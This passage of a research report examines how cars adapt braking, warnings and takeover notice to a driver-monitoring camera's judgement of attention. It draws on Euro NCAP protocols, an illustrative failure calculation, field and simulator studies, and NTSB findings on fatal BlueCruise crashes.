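The driver's state also affects the crash-avoidance score, which comes from separate tests. In Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the manufacturer predicts the car's results at many combinations of speed and impact position, and the laboratory checks a random sample. Results range from green, meaning the car avoids the collision, through yellow, orange and brown to red, the worst. The standard range covers the basic versions of each test, and the extended range adds other impact positions and speeds.

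Euro NCAP's "Links to Driver State" section lets the manufacturer have selected tests run with the more sensitive setting. To qualify, the car must earn more than half of the 7.6 points available for earlier collision warning or braking, and must react earlier for drowsy and sleeping drivers. If the car loses track of the driver's state, it must return to its nominal setting within a second. The table shows what Euro NCAP requires of a car that qualifies.

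| Test | Attentive driver | State unknown | Distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard range, away from its edge | As predicted, but the warning may be later | As predicted | As predicted or better |
| Standard range, next to the extended range | Any result except red | As predicted | As predicted |
| Extended range | No requirement, and the car may do nothing | Any result except red | As predicted |

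In these tests, the laboratory uses a distracted driver or covers the camera, whichever lets the car match its prediction, but never uses an attentive driver. The rating therefore describes how well the car protects a distracted driver, or one whose state it cannot determine. An attentive driver can expect the same braking only in the first row, and the laboratory does not confirm this in its crash-avoidance runs.

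The middle row can include large differences in outcome between attentive and distracted drivers. For a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, green means no impact and brown means an impact at 20 to 30 km/h. With 9 m/s² of braking, a car that starts braking 0.95 seconds before impact stops just in time, while one that starts at 0.75 seconds hits the motorcycle at 26 km/h. If that test lies at the edge of the standard range, the manufacturer may use the earlier timing for distracted drivers and the later one for attentive drivers. The car would then earn a full mark for the test, although its result with an attentive driver who failed to brake would be worth only a quarter of a mark.

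In the extended range, the manufacturer may switch the response off for attentive drivers in several tests with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as in tests with other vehicles. The extended range is worth only 4 of the 40 points for collisions with cars and motorcycles. But a missing response could be serious if an attentive driver has failed to notice a cyclist.

Euro NCAP allows this because an attentive driver usually brakes or steers before the system has to, and an intervention just as they do so can startle them. Manufacturers can also make braking more sensitive if the change affects only distracted drivers. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test from 40 km/h or above, Euro NCAP requires evidence that it rarely brakes without cause. Reserving the strongest response for distracted drivers presumably makes that evidence easier to produce.

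As with time budgets, whether the 200-millisecond rule adds or removes protection depends on the baseline. A car that brakes 1.2 seconds before impact for distracted drivers and 1.0 seconds for attentive ones meets the rule. If the manufacturer's earlier model always braked at 1.0 seconds, the new car brakes earlier for distracted drivers, but if the earlier model always braked at 1.2 seconds, the new car brakes later for attentive ones. A buyer would need to know the timing for attentive drivers, as well as the score, to tell which change the manufacturer made.

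### Lane support for attentive drivers

Lane support steers a drifting car back into its lane. Drivers may find it irritating when they have moved over on purpose, for instance to give a parked lorry more room. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) gives three points to a car that reduces its lane support in such cases, either by making the steering much easier to override or by not intervening at all.

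The conditions are stricter than for braking. The driver must be unimpaired, looking at the road, and steering in a way that suggests the departure is intentional. Even if the driver is attentive, the car must keep its full response at the edge of the road and when another vehicle is oncoming or overtaking. It must also restore the full response soon enough to keep the car in its lane if the driver looks away for up to four seconds.

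Requiring a sign of intention protects a driver who is staring ahead without taking anything in. Such a driver drifts without steering deliberately, so the car should still correct the drift. The braking rules, however, allow a car to respond later or not at all without similar evidence, such as a foot moving to the brake.

Euro NCAP also tests lane support at the road edge with the driver's state unknown, so those results describe the car's default behaviour. It could run the frontal tests the same way and report the gain for distracted drivers separately, so buyers could see both.

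## The cost of smaller margins for drivers judged attentive

Under Euro NCAP's rules, a car may brake later for a driver who is watching the road, and in some tests it need not brake at all. A car could also give attentive drivers shorter notice before handing over control. Drivers whom the camera correctly classifies as attentive would probably welcome both changes. The added risk falls mainly on drivers it wrongly classifies as attentive, and the car cannot identify them.

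### The case for smaller margins

Attentive drivers usually have time to spare. In the Iowa traffic-jam study, those who were looking at the road when the obstacle appeared nearly always took over in time, even with the shortest windows. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, had 14 people ride in a real car that steered itself along an Austrian test track. Each of them did three tasks in turn, including finding screws in a bag of chocolate balls and typing a text backwards on a phone. How quickly they took over depended strongly on the task. (The request always came 30 seconds after the automation started, so they may have learned to expect it.)

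Giving drivers more time than they need has drawbacks. At Level 3, an early takeover request cuts short whatever the driver was doing. In ordinary driving, a long gap takes up road space, and an early warning alerts drivers to a vehicle they have already seen. Adaptive timing gave drivers of the SAVE-IT car far fewer collision warnings, which should help them trust the remaining ones.

These arguments are mostly about comfort and efficiency. Shorter notice makes attentive drivers safer only if long notice is dangerous, for example because drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm.

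### Whether early notice looks like a false alarm

Liang and colleagues base this claim on Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, and on an analysis of the field by Skrickij, Šabanovič and Žuraulis (2020). In Huang and Pitts's experiment, which did not test the claim, 24 students played a spot-the-difference game in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 97 km/h until the car issued a takeover request, either four or seven seconds before roadworks.

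When they had seven seconds, the students took control 0.04 seconds later and their peak acceleration was 5 per cent lower. They changed lanes about 2.9 seconds after the request in both cases, so nearly all the extra time was left as a buffer.

Huang and Pitts mention false alarms only in their discussion, where they cite older research on warnings and write that drivers given too much notice "may disregard an urgent signal as a false alarm" or forget it. Their own experiment did not test this, because seven seconds is not long notice, real roadworks followed every takeover request, and no driver was supposed to be watching the road when the request came.

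Experiments have found little sign that longer notice leads drivers to ignore requests or respond much later. In a study by Wu and colleagues, listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers took over in an average of 3.47 seconds with 11 seconds' notice and 3.08 seconds with 15, the longest notice tested and the one the researchers recommended. On the Swedish test track, doubling the notice from nine to 18 seconds delayed drivers by only 0.6 seconds. In Munich, most drivers preferred the early monitoring requests, although nothing happened after three in five of them. These experiments were short, and it is reasonable to worry that drivers might still learn to ignore early requests over months of use, but there is little evidence of that so far.

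Drivers react faster on short notice, but that is a poor reason to shorten the notice, because they are reacting under pressure. In *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles*, a simulator study with 24 participants, a three-second lead time produced the fastest reactions, but drivers also reported a high workload.

An early request also differs from a false alarm because a driver who puts down a book and reaches the closed lane 15 seconds later learns that the request was correct. Liang expects confusion particularly when drivers can't readily see why they need to take over. The car could solve that by showing the reason, such as "roadworks in 500 metres", without shortening the notice.

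Another solution is to give notice in stages. In the simulator study *When there is no rush to take over*, 32 people approached motorway exits. The study compared a single takeover request with a sequence of information, warning and command. Drivers are unlikely to mistake the first stage for a false alarm, because it does not yet require them to act.

Liang and colleagues' review describes an inverted U, in which outcomes worsen once the time budget is longer than needed. This is also weaker support for shorter notice than it looks, because the curve combines safety, comfort and efficiency into one outcome. The reviewers expect safety and takeover quality to stay high beyond the peak, and attribute the decline to inefficient takeovers that drivers like less. The curve is qualitative, and they call for experiments to measure it.

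### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much mistakes by a camera-based monitor could matter. In this example, drivers are inattentive at 20 per cent of handovers. The monitor catches 90 per cent of these cases and correctly judges 95 per cent of attentive drivers to be attentive. A handover fails if the driver does not regain safe control in time, although the car might still avoid a crash by stopping itself.

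| Driver | Failure rate, long margin | Failure rate, short margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Inattentive | 0.5% | 5% |

The adaptive car gives the short margin to drivers the monitor classifies as attentive and the long margin to everyone else. The next table shows the failures in 100,000 handovers.

| Driver, and how the car classes the driver | Handovers | Failures, always long | Failures, always short | Failures, adaptive |
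|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, classed attentive | 76,000 | 76 | 114 | 114 |
| Attentive, classed distracted | 4,000 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Inattentive, classed distracted | 18,000 | 90 | 900 | 90 |
| Inattentive, classed attentive | 2,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 100,000 | 180 | 1,120 | 308 |

The failure rate is 0.31 per cent with the adaptive margin, compared with 1.12 per cent with the short fixed margin and 0.18 per cent with the long one. The inattentive drivers whom the monitor misses account for only 2 per cent of handovers but about a third of the adaptive car's failures.

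The adaptive car has almost three-quarters fewer failures than a car that always uses the short margin, but 71 per cent more than one that always uses the long margin.

If the long margin is ten seconds and the short one seven, the adaptive car saves 78,000 drivers three seconds each, or 65 hours in total. It also has 128 extra failures, about one for every half-hour saved. Some people might accept that if a failure usually ends with the car stopping safely in its lane, but the time saved would not be worth it if many failures ended in crashes.

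### When a smaller margin could reduce risk

The adaptive car and the car with a long fixed margin differ only in how they treat drivers classed as attentive. Let a be the failure rate of truly attentive drivers and d that of inattentive ones, each with the long or the short margin. Let m be the number of missed inattentive drivers for each attentive driver whom the monitor clears. Cutting the margin reduces the total number of failures only if:

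a(long) − a(short) > m × ( d(short) − d(long) )

Cutting the margin reduces risk only if shorter notice helps attentive drivers more than it harms the inattentive drivers the monitor misses, weighted by how often it misses them. As long as shorter notice harms inattentive drivers, a smaller margin can therefore reduce risk only if shorter notice itself makes attentive drivers safer. Otherwise, it gives up some safety for comfort.

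Shorter notice may increase total failures even if it helps attentive drivers. In the example, m is 2,000 / 76,000, or one missed driver for every 38 attentive drivers cleared, and shorter notice raises a missed driver's failure rate by 4.5 percentage points. To offset this, attentive drivers' failure rate would have to fall by about 0.12 points. It is only 0.10 per cent with the long margin, so the adaptive car would have more failures even if attentive drivers never failed with the short one.

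The false-alarm argument could change this if long notice were more dangerous than the example assumes. With everything else unchanged, the adaptive car would break even only if attentive drivers failed at 0.27 per cent of handovers with the long margin, nearly three times the assumed rate. An experiment on overlong notice would need to find an effect of about that size. Distracted drivers could also mistake early notice for a false alarm, and shortening the notice for attentive drivers would not help distracted ones.

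A better camera alone cannot reverse the result. Even if the monitor never missed an inattentive driver, the adaptive car would have 218 failures, compared with 180 for the car with the long margin, because attentive drivers do slightly worse with the short margin. The monitor's mistakes do more harm at Level 3 because drivers are allowed to read. If drivers were inattentive at 60 per cent of handovers instead of 20, the adaptive car would have 629 failures and the car with the long margin 340.

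### Lapses after the decision and drivers the camera reads badly

The calculation assumes that a driver whom the monitor correctly judges attentive will be ready when the request comes. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of these 76,000 drivers are no readier than an inattentive driver. About 38 of those 760 would then fail with the short margin, instead of one, and about four would fail with the long margin.

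One reason is that attention can lapse after the car has set the margin. Suppose the car checks the driver ten seconds before the roadworks, finds them attentive and delays the request until seven seconds before. If 2 per cent of the drivers judged attentive pick up a phone in those three seconds, the adaptive car has about 74 more failures. The car can avoid many of these failures if it keeps checking and sends the request as soon as the driver looks away, although detecting the glance also takes time.

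A car takes much longer to widen its following distance than a driver takes to glance at a phone. Emergency braking can switch to its more sensitive setting almost at once, so its margin is better suited to changing with each glance.

The monitor also makes more errors with some drivers than with others. The one in the calculation detects 90 per cent of inattentive drivers on average, but glasses, eyelid shape or an awkward seating position can make some people much harder to track. In *Adaptive automation*, a simulator study in which automation switched on when the driver looked away, the eye tracker lost some drivers' eyes more often than others'.

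Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of cases of inattention for six drivers in seven but only 60 per cent for the seventh. The average detection rate is still 90 per cent, and the overall failure rate is still 0.31 per cent. But the seventh driver's failure rate is 0.58 per cent, more than three times what it would be with the long margin. If the monitor misses more cases because of their glasses or their face, they will run that risk at every handover. An average over all drivers therefore cannot show whether a smaller margin is acceptable for each of them.

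### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

Drivers can also fail while looking straight at the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish track, in a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The automation worked almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing either a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle from a bend several seconds earlier.

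In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers got only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked automatically for an obstacle. More than a third of them took their eyes off the path for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car gave no warning and did not brake. They got more explicit instructions, and reminders whenever they looked away for too long. Sixteen read a short manual stating that they were responsible for supervising the car. The other 60 also had about half an hour of training, including a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. Half of those 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

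The reminders made drivers watch the path more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, these drivers had their eyes on the path 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle.

| Preparation and requirement | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Bag | 4 of 15 |
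| Training | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and groups this small could hide a moderate benefit from any one measure.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 realised too late that they had to act. One of them recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". On average, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those who avoided the obstacle rated it at 3.8.

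Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers. All 21 crashes happened among the 46 drivers who reported high trust. The high-trust drivers began steering a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, and none braked. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel steered no earlier than the others.

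The drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers. The setting was also artificial. The drivers worked for the company that made the car, test staff sat behind them, there was no other traffic, and some drivers said that hitting the target would probably have been harmless. The 28 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of what would happen on a public road. The new analysis used the same people, so it is not an independent replication.

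Two other studies had similar findings, though neither repeated the experiment. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers responded to hazards later and came closer to a collision with the automation on than when driving manually. *Driver Glance Behaviour in Intersection Crashes* (2018), a master's thesis, examined recordings of real crashes and found that in most of them the driver had possibly seen the threat and kept watching it, but acted too late. Watching a threat without acting in time is therefore probably not unique to automated cars.

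A clear takeover request seems to help a great deal. In the later Swedish test, which used a similar manoeuvre and balloon car, the automated car requested a takeover at least nine seconds ahead, and all 33 drivers avoided the obstacle. Victor and colleagues' result therefore matters most at Level 2, where the car may reach an obstacle without telling the driver to act.

A Level 2 car that followed more closely or warned later when drivers were attentive would have done so for many of the drivers who crashed. The reminders would have made these smaller margins more likely, because they brought drivers' eyes back to the road without correcting what some of them expected the car to do. Most of the trained drivers who crashed eventually realised that they had to act, so another second or two might have let several of them avoid crashing.

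### Designs that limit the harm

A designer can reduce the cost of the monitor's mistakes in several ways. The table extends the earlier calculation with more illustrative inputs:

- A medium margin gives failure rates of 0.11 per cent for attentive drivers and 1.5 per cent for inattentive ones.
- A cautious monitor clears a driver only when it has strong evidence. It catches 98 per cent of inattentive drivers but clears only 70 per cent of attentive ones.
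- An extra-long margin reduces inattentive drivers' failure rate to 0.3 per cent and leaves attentive drivers' rate at 0.10 per cent.

| Design | Handovers with less than the long margin | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Long margin for everyone | 0% | 180 |
| Short margin for drivers classed attentive | 78% | 308 |
| Medium margin for drivers classed attentive | 78% | 208 |
| Short margin, cautious monitor | 56% | 226 |
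| Medium margin, cautious monitor | 56% | 190 |
| Long margin, extra-long for drivers classed distracted | 0% | 144 |

Only the last design, which never shortens anyone's margin, has fewer failures than giving every driver the long margin. That advantage depends on extra time helping distracted drivers, and the Iowa experiment was too small to settle whether it does.

The same principle can apply when the person does the driving. A simulator study with 91 participants, co-written by de Winter, included a monitor that turns on automated control as a backup when the driver is distracted. If the monitor misses a distracted driver, that person is still driving an ordinary car.

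A floor limits how far the margin can shrink. Replacing the short margin with the medium one removes about four-fifths of the extra failures in the calculation, because it gives distracted drivers whom the camera misses much more time. The floor should be the shortest margin that a distracted driver can manage. With the takeover times assumed earlier, giving 99 in 100 drivers at least four seconds after taking over requires 9.1 seconds' notice for attentive drivers and 13.6 for distracted ones. A floor that met this standard for distracted drivers would be 13.6 seconds, which would leave no room to shorten the margin for drivers judged attentive. Any lower floor leaves some risk to the drivers whom the camera misses.

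A designer can also have the car treat every uncertain case as distraction, as the Iowa counter does when the camera loses the driver's face. This doesn't help when the monitor classifies a driver as attentive with high confidence but is wrong, as it would be with a driver who is staring ahead and waiting for the car to brake.

Hysteresis means using a stricter condition for reducing the margin than for increasing it. The car might add margin after one second of looking away and remove it only after ten seconds of watching the road. If a driver repeatedly read for ten seconds and looked up for three, a car that cut the margin after two seconds of looking up would do so in every cycle, while a car that required ten seconds would keep the larger margin throughout.

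A monitor that tracks attention over a longer period might catch some drivers whom a shorter-term one judges attentive. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise a follow-up analysis in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments had paid little visual attention to the road over the preceding half-hour, although nearly all were looking at it in the last two seconds. An engineer designing a rule from this would also need to know how many of the drivers who avoided the obstacle had paid little attention over the same half-hour. Drivers whose gaze was unusually concentrated on the road also had a higher risk of crashing, but a monitor that only added up time spent looking ahead would rate them the most attentive.

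## How drivers respond to a car that adjusts to them

The failure rates in the last section are based on the assumption that drivers are inattentive at a fixed share of handovers, however the car behaves. But over weeks of use, drivers learn how long they can look away before a warning comes and how little they have to do to end it. If the car also varies its margins, drivers can learn how those change too.

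Researchers do not appear to have followed drivers for weeks in a car whose margins depend on the driver's attention. The closest evidence comes from cars with ordinary attention reminders. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied two of these cars, following each driver for about a month.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

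In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered about 19,600 kilometres with Autopilot on.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the steering wheel, not the driver's eyes. If it detected no turning force, a silent message and a flashing blue light appeared on the centre screen. After up to 15 seconds the car beeped, and after up to ten more it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip. Drivers could end the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a scroll button on it.

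| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 km | 163 | 206 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 km | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |

Drivers triggered more silent reminders over the month but let far fewer of them escalate. By week 4 they took both hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. In the seconds around silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Glances away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone.

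In the Iowa simulator, reminders led drivers to face the road more during a 40-minute drive, which supports the hope that frequent feedback from adaptive cars will make drivers more attentive. Over a month with Autopilot, however, drivers mainly became better at answering the reminders. The sensor may have contributed to this, because in week 1 most reminders came while the driver was already touching the wheel but not moving it. Drivers could therefore learn that the car was checking for a nudge of the wheel rather than for attention to the road.

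The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time before a silent reminder but only 56 per cent of the time during it, because they looked at the screen instead.

Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only in the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after each reminder, and about a third of the silent reminders had no usable glance data. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects that driver's behaviour.

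The researchers suggest basing escalation on the driver's record, such as how often reminders have come and how far they went. The car would then adapt to a habit, which is harder to fake with a nudge than a single glance. They have not tested this idea.

### Looking away more when the car does more

For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks each. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. They then coded from video how often drivers used their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as a phone, food or grooming. The table gives the results as a share of motorway driving time.

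| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before both updates | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B, between updates | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C, after both updates | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were more careful with the automation than without it, but their distraction later more than tripled. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

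The increases in the first two groups are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second half, so its 24.7 per cent amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, grooming and doing similar tasks. Group C accounted for 26 of the study's roughly 31 hours with Pilot Assist. It also drove more, and its training emphasised the benefits of the system, so the updates may not explain the difference. One update had made the reminders more urgent, but this evidently did not keep Group C's attention on the road.

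A study by the American Automobile Association (AAA), described in AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*, also found that attention warnings became more frequent over six to eight weeks. But the drivers used the automation less in heavy traffic and bad weather, so they were still judging when they could safely rely on it.

None of these studies tested whether drivers would look away more because the car had given them a larger margin. In the last section's illustrative figures, giving extra time to drivers classed as distracted cut failures from 180 to 144 per 100,000 handovers. That reduction would disappear if drivers responded by being inattentive at 36 per cent of handovers instead of 20. Extra inattention would do more harm in a car that cuts the margin for drivers classed as attentive.

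### Glances that reset Ford's timer

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show what can happen when a brief glance counts as attention. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera tracks their gaze. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

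In these cars, BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away for five continuous seconds. It showed a message in the instrument display and sounded a chime, but delayed the chime by three seconds if the driver was already looking at that display. A continuous sound and a vibration followed. If the driver still did not look up, the car braked to 10 km/h or to a stop.

A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would therefore get no warning, despite watching the road only 4 per cent of the time. The repeat requests in the UN rule for Level 2, described earlier, partly address this problem.

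In San Antonio, Texas, a car travelling at 120 km/h hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane at night, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver was following navigation directions. His gaze in the last five seconds, according to the NTSB, went like this:

- navigation screen for 1.4 seconds, road for 0.4
- navigation screen for 1.6 seconds, road for 0.4
- navigation screen for 1.0 second, road for 0.2

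BlueCruise classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, but it had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The investigators estimate that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, while Euro NCAP's limit for repeated glances is 10 seconds. The AttenD buffer described earlier would have emptied 2.3 seconds before impact even if it had started full. That is too late to stop from 120 km/h, but a car using AttenD would not have classed him as attentive throughout.

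In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 116 km/h through a 72 km/h work zone hit two stationary vehicles, killing their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and was probably using a phone. The car's camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the final five seconds before the crash. When investigators had someone hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

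Neither car braked. Above 105 km/h, Ford's cruise control ignored vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because braking for a misread sign or bridge would endanger the traffic behind. Ford told investigators that it would not expect emergency braking systems of that generation to react in such conditions. Making the brakes more sensitive for distracted drivers would probably not have helped, because the system must recognise an obstacle before it can brake. The monitor classed both drivers as attentive, so a car that reduced its margins for attentive drivers would have reduced them in both cases.

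According to Newsday, Ford says the system monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers about short glances away from the road that add up, distinguish looking at a phone in the line of sight from looking at the road, and time their alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new Level 2 car, but it credited Ford with going further than manufacturers that rely on steering force alone.

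Investigators had difficulty finding out what the cars had done, and needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars to record driver alerts, engagement and faults. If an adaptive car crashed, investigators would also need to know which margin it was using and how it had classified the driver.

Crash counts are no substitute for such records, because they depend partly on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Manufacturers must report certain Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, and Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the reports. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an owners' forum.

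General Motors' comparable hands-free system, Super Cruise, also uses a camera to monitor the driver. In an older IIHS survey covered in Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving*, many regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist recalled having to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected.

### Tesla's reminders and the traffic

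Tesla appears to relax the reminders in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its more capable Level 2 system, when traffic is light. In December 2025 an owner asked whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed longer phone use. Chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). Tesla can still suspend a driver's access after five attention violations.

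Texting while driving is illegal in almost all of the United States, and Tesla's Model Y manual asks drivers not to use phones with Autopilot on (Fortune, 2025). In Longport's informal road test, *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive*, the car sometimes allowed phone use without a reminder but gave alerts in heavy congestion. One tester's drive is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Musk's reply.

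This is a form of adaptation, because the car requires less attention when few vehicles are around. But light traffic does not rule out a sudden hazard. The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 in the morning, when a rule based on traffic would probably have been most lenient. In both Ford crashes, a vehicle ahead had swerved around the stopped one moments earlier.

Tesla has also asked European regulators to let the car start manoeuvres regardless of the driver's state, which would remove the UN rule's seven-second wait after a request to look at the road. Tesla's submission, *Article 39*, reports that of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America, 0.6 per cent (about 3 million) came within seven seconds after such a request, and 2.5 per cent (about 13 million) within seven seconds after any driver-monitoring warning.

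The figures Tesla takes as evidence that drivers are highly attentive measure how often the monitor issued warnings, and a monitor that allows phone use in light traffic will issue few. Observing drivers directly would give better evidence. Tesla did so in Europe, where over 90 per cent of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed the lane line, but those drivers were in its engineering vehicles.

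Tesla also reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD than in its cars driven manually with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. Since owners choose when to use FSD, the difference cannot show whether relaxed reminders are safe.

Some owners evade the monitoring. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, described drivers posting videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching television. The following month, a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that Europe had already approved FSD, based on a safety file that Tesla asked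 to keep sealed. Videos cannot show how common the behaviour is, and some may be staged. In a car with adaptive margins, a driver who fools the monitor will also get whatever margin it gives to attentive drivers.

### The same road on different days

An adaptive car may leave a larger gap to the car ahead on Tuesday than it did on Monday, on the same road and in the same traffic, because the driver looked at a phone on Tuesday. This might confuse drivers, but researchers have studied confusion less than any other possible response.

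Recordings of real takeovers suggest that drivers are more likely to take over when the automation lets the vehicle ahead loom more than a person would. Looming is the speed at which a gap is closing relative to the distance left. Wang and Zhou fitted a model based on looming to the way drivers braked after taking over. They then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the moments before, and compared that with what the automation did.

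If drivers step in when the car approaches more closely than they would, a car that brakes later for attentive drivers may prompt those drivers to take over. They would be unable to tell a deliberate change from a fault. This is only an inference, because the recordings contain no video of the driver and the cars did not adapt to attention.

Drivers also carry over habits from the system they know. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), people used to automation that switches off when they steer are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. A car that responds differently to attention and distraction could teach the same driver both willingness and reluctance to steer.

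Predictability also has a drawback, because it lets drivers learn the system's limits. In three cases, Autopilot departed from its usual sequence and jumped from the silent reminder straight to the lockout stage. This would have surprised a driver who counted on 15 quiet seconds. Such irregularity makes a system harder to exploit but also harder to understand.

### Whether to tell the driver

The car could display a message whenever it changes its margin, but researchers do not seem to have compared drivers who get such a message with drivers who don't. The closest evidence concerns Autopilot's lockout, which the car announced with a large red message that automated steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch the system back on, two of them within two seconds on at least one occasion. Mueller and colleagues suspect that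 drivers either missed the message or did not understand it, though some may have been checking whether the lockout was real.

There are good reasons not to tell drivers when the car increases its margin. They do not need to do anything about it, and a message that the car leaves more room when they look away could encourage them to look away. A live indicator would also show them how long they have to look up to restore the normal setting, so they would learn to game the monitor faster. The message would draw their eyes to a screen, as the Autopilot reminders did.

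A smaller margin is different because it leaves the driver less time to act. A driver who had come to rely on the SAVE-IT car's early warnings to distracted drivers might watch a gap close and wait for a warning. In Munich, three drivers hit pedestrians in a similar way, while waiting for a takeover request that did not come.

Drivers therefore have a strong claim to be told that the car will do less for them when they are watching the road. Explaining this once, when they first use the system, would avoid distracting them with a message while they drive. But it may not change what they do, since training on the limits of the automation did not prevent crashes in the Volvo experiments. Mueller and colleagues also note that many owners misunderstand the lockout in their own cars. A lockout is much easier to explain than a warning that comes later when the driver is paying attention.
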